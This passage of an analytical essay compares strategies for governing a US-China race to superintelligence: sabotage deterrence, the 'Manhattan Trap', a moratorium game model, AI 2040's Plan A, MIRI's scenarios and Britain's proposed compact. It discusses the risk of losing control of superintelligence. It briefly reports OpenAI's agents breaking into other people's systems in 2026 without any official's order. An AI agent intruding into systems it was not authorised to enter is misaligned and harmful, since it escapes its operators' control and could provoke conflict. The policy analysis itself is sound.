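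Under sabotage deterrence, a company could still lead the market and make a lot of money, but its lead would not get it to superintelligence, because a rival state would disable the project first. A company that planned to build superintelligence first and then use it to protect everyone could not carry out that plan. Beijing would see such a pivotal act by an American company as the bid for dominance that sabotage is supposed to prevent.

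The most basic objection is that progress in AI is hard to see. Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the stand-off stays stable only if countries can see each other's projects clearly and damage them. Both are probably easy while frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but better algorithms could make them harder. Outsiders already misjudge the leading companies, as they did with the computing power behind Anthropic's 2026 models.

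It's also unclear what should trigger an attack. A government might act when a training run passes a certain size, when AI starts to automate AI research, or when a model threatens its nuclear forces. A large training run can produce a harmless model, and waiting until nuclear forces are threatened may be too late. Automation of AI research is the most sensible trigger, but it happens gradually, and the people doing it disagree about how far along they are.

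Sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence, in which a government threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage has to come before the superintelligence exists, so a government must act on a guess. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that one side mistakes an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and attacks it, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten years is about 40 per cent.

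An attack could then escalate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, were especially worried about projects becoming very hard to hack or sabotage. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes, a situation they thought would be dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher make the related point that security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let a rival superpower in. In this stand-off, a responsible precaution, such as the better security Anthropic sought with its six-week delay, could make a foreign government more likely to resort to missiles.

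The historical evidence for the idea is mixed. States have attacked the nuclear programmes of weaker countries, but they have been much more careful with great powers. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, and raised the possibility with Moscow. They did not go ahead, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The Soviet Union responded to the American bomb with espionage and a crash programme to build its own.

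Hendrycks and Khoja replied to their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They expect capable states to threaten sabotage anyway, and want measures that would make those threats less dangerous. This is a fair defence of the measures, since moving data centres away from cities would save lives whether or not deterrence worked, but a weaker defence of relying on sabotage to prevent superintelligence. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument as starting from a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival. In 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing was behaving as though it had that fear.

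### *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman try to show that the case for an American race to superintelligence defeats itself. They say the race assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They don't argue that either assumption is true.

The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved very suddenly near the end. Otherwise, other countries could keep up, or see defeat coming and interfere. The advantage would also have to overcome nuclear weapons, because a country that could still destroy American cities would not be at America's mercy.

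If all this is true, the race leads to three dangers, and the winner has to survive every one of them.

- **War.** A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the AI was ready. The leader could avoid this only if the rival didn't understand what was happening, if the project stayed secret, or if the rival thought it could still win. If the rival doesn't understand, there is no race to win. Secrecy is unlikely for something so large. A rival that still hopes to win must be close behind, so the leader has no time to spare for safety.
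- **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat every army would be the worst possible thing to lose control of. The sudden improvement that makes it decisive also gives researchers the least time to learn how to control it.
- **Concentrated power.** Whoever controlled the AI could dominate the United States as easily as China. This might be a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment.

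The first danger, an attack by a losing rival, is a particular problem for the company-centred view. The long lead that careful companies want for safety work also convinces the rival that it can't win fairly. A very sudden breakthrough might avoid an attack if it were complete before anyone noticed, though Amadori thought this extremely unlikely.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma. Each government prefers to hold back if it believes the other will, unlike companies in a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

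Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think monitoring could work even if it is far from perfect.

But that low figure depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth 3, each government would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other would restrain itself. If it were worth 2.2, each would need to be 83 per cent sure. A president who badly wants to win, or who thinks the danger is exaggerated, may value mutual restraint about this little.

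A second reply is that many people who want America to stay ahead want faster growth and a stronger economy, not military dominance, so the trap doesn't apply to them. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a general lead in technology from a race to superintelligence. Governments can also help their companies race without announcing a national project. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, at the White House in January 2025, and China didn't respond with force.

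The most serious problem is monitoring. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control would probably fail for AI in general, because the same systems have military and civilian uses and both are spread throughout society. They think it would be easier for superintelligence, because a project to build it would stand apart from ordinary AI. But each step towards superintelligence has also been a product, and one data centre can serve customers and train the next model. If superintelligence arrives as a new version of an existing paid product, inspectors will have trouble telling a forbidden project from a permitted business.

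### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two rival countries would choose to pause out of self-interest. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but anyone can check their formulas.

Each country either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe, or races, which leaves a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. If there is a catastrophe, both countries lose C, which can be much larger than 1.

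If two equal countries both pause, and W is 1, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 per cent with the paper's main settings, but 15 per cent of those wins end in catastrophe. Racing is therefore worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which falls below 0.5 once C passes about 1.6. A government would pause alongside its rival if it thought the step from defeat to catastrophe was more than about 1.6 times as bad as the step from victory to defeat.

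More generally, a country will pause if its rival pauses when

C > W(1 − e^(−B))P/(1 − s) − 1.

Here P is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, s is the safety of a racing country (0.85), and B measures how much racing helps. B equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about who will win (0.1 in the main example). With these numbers, the condition becomes C > 5.18P − 1. Pausing while the rival races requires much more fear (C > 19.7P − 1).

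These formulas show what a lead does to the chances of a pause:

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | If C is too low for a joint pause | Joint pause possible once C passes | Joint pause needs no trust once C passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Both race | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | Both race | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 95% | Leader pauses, follower races | 3.9 | 3.9 |

As the lead grows, the leader becomes more willing to pause and the follower less willing, because the follower can win only by cutting corners on safety. A modest lead therefore makes a joint pause harder to start. But a large lead removes the problem of trust, because the leader will pause whatever the follower does. The follower then only has to decide whether it fears catastrophe enough to join.

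A joint pause is easier to achieve when the winner's advantage is smaller. If W falls to 0.7, two equal countries need a C of only 0.8 for a pause to be possible. More uncertainty about who would win also makes a pause easier. But if racing carried a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, the two countries would need a C of 2.9.

In the paper's version of a moratorium, both countries pause, but the formulas still have one of them win and collect the prize. This is closer to a slow and perfectly safe race than to a ban. Under a real ban nobody would win, which should appeal to a follower that expects to lose and put off a confident leader. The table therefore probably makes followers look too reluctant to accept a ban, and leaders too willing.

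C also depends on what officials believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, and cite open letters, American polls, President Biden's 2023 order and the international safety summits. Some of this evidence is out of date, since President Trump revoked the order. They also offer much less evidence about China, although its government signed the declaration from the first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023.

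### Who "the US" and "China" are

These models include governments, but they treat each country as one person with one set of wishes. Roussel and colleagues admit this is a simplification. The United States elects a president every four years, and a party that wants to keep power may make choices that hurt the country in the long run.

People make the same simplification when they say that China is trying to keep its access to advanced chips by smuggling them, buying ones just below the legal limit and making its own. Smugglers want profit, and Alibaba wants chips so it can compete with Tencent. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that the companies wanted, apparently to help domestic chipmakers. In the United States, officials limited chip exports, and Nvidia designed slower chips that it could still sell in China. Google probably worries more about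 Microsoft's supply of chips than about Alibaba's.

In 2026, "the US lead" mostly describes several companies that are trying to beat each other and may not share their best methods with their government, let alone with one another. The phrase still has some meaning, because American companies pay American taxes and obey American law, and their government could stop them from supplying an enemy in wartime. It becomes more accurate if the government takes control of the country's AI developers.

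In the trust dilemma, two governments could both prefer restraint while every company in both countries would gain by speeding up, as in Gan's company model. An agreement between presidents would then hold only if each could control firms at home that wanted to break it.

Whether one person plans all of a government's actions matters even more for sabotage. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. President Kennedy chose not to retaliate at once. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison used the crisis to show how badly people can misread a country's actions if they assume that one person planned them all.

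AI adds another way to make this mistake. No US official ordered OpenAI's agents to break into other people's systems in 2026. If a similar swarm of agents broke into a Chinese military network during a crisis, Chinese officials might reasonably think the United States had begun its sabotage, and they would have to decide how to respond before anyone at OpenAI had worked out what the agents had done.

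### Plan A

The most detailed plan with governments as the main players is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It is a scenario that the group recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, but their action delays it until 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal.

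The two governments first declare where their AI chips are and stop training new models for a time, though data centres can still run existing ones. After long negotiations, training resumes under a rule called Total Research Transparency. Frontier companies then have to publish their algorithms, according to hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises a July interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained how enforcement would work. About 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion at first and might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

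Each country would also be able to destroy the other's newer chips if the deal collapsed. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's chips, or the chips might sit in third countries, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. This addresses the problem Gan found in the two-country model, where a pause becomes harder to police as chips pile up. Cheating later brings less of an advantage if each side can destroy the chips the other has added.

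Companies would survive under Plan A, and several would stay at about the same level. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group was "not exactly de-growthers". Rodriguez and Cox (2026) note in their account of the interview that each government would regulate its own companies while others checked, with no single global regulator. A lead in algorithms would be worth very little, because rivals could read how the leader got it. Researchers would therefore have almost no reason to join one developer to help it win, though good safety research at any of them would spread quickly.

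Critics doubt that the governments could agree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has a lot of detail on how to watch and destroy chips, but almost none on how the two governments would decide what to allow. This gap could be serious if American officials want to permit a training run and Chinese officials don't, because threatening to destroy each other's data centres is a poor way to settle the disagreement.

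A harder objection, from Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that the plan attracts China by offering access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which the US government would least like to give away. But China would see a deal that protected the American lead as an attempt to contain it. Monitoring can show whether both governments are keeping a deal, but they must first want the same deal.

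Friedman is right that this is the main obstacle, but the United States may have less to lose by giving up its lead than it seems. If its government thought theft likely, it could expect to lose part of that roughly seven-month lead anyway. To give up the lead, it would still have to fear losing control of AI more than losing its place.

The longer the pause lasts, the greater the chance that somebody secretly builds a superintelligence. Kokotajlo's group thinks a hidden project with smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That would be reassuring after training resumes, but during the pause there are no faster open projects.

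### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They rated the risks of each:

| Scenario | Role left to companies | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | They keep selling existing safe AI and stop frontier development | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
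| US national project | The government draws their work into its own project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | They lead, with limited rules | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | They stay below the level that would provoke an attack | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The light-touch scenario gives companies the most freedom and is close to both the world of 2026 and the company-centred view. Barnett and Scher saw no "credible story for how this situation is stable in the long run". They expected governments to become more involved as AI became important to armies and economies. They also expected developers to release very capable open models, which could help terrorists make biological weapons.

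In the national project, the American government races to build advanced AI and then tries to control its development everywhere. It has to keep its lead, avoid a war, solve alignment and prevent a power grab at home. Barnett and Scher rate three of the four risks they assess for this scenario as high.

One proposal is to build an off switch, meaning the monitoring, laws and institutions that would let governments halt frontier AI together. Countries could build it before agreeing to use it. Even people who doubt that AI will escape human control might want one, since it would also help against terrorists.

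People who want a halt made these ratings, and their "low" for war looks optimistic. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries in such an agreement should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Katzke and Futerman hope fear of war would be enough to make countries comply, but a halt that relied on that fear would share some of the dangers of sabotage deterrence. The main difference is that everyone would have agreed on the limits in advance.

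MIRI later drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and stop dangerous research, but let people keep using today's AI. In the version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues thought the plan would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but admitted that the political will didn't exist.

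### The Manchester Compact

Britain's plan asks much less of everyone. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control. He wants to reach a "Manchester Compact" while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

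1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so governments and the public know about them.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Companies have a large part in this. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before the announcement and planned to speak to Sam Altman. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them help from Britain's AI Security Institute in testing their models. The companies would keep building frontier AI and competing for the lead, while outsiders learned more about the risks.

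A government that took the first guardrail seriously would have to forbid superintelligence if nobody could show that it would do what people want. But the announcement doesn't limit speed or computing power, or penalize companies that ignore the guardrails. The AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and those might fill some of the gaps.

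Britain can host the talks but can't make the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, accept the result. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the plan needs both countries' support. The G20 includes both, but it works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding, so its members can agree on a principle much more easily than on inspections.

Britain has some power of its own because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Parliament could require DeepMind to meet the four guardrails without waiting for other governments. But according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. One reason to wait is that Google could move some of DeepMind's work to California.
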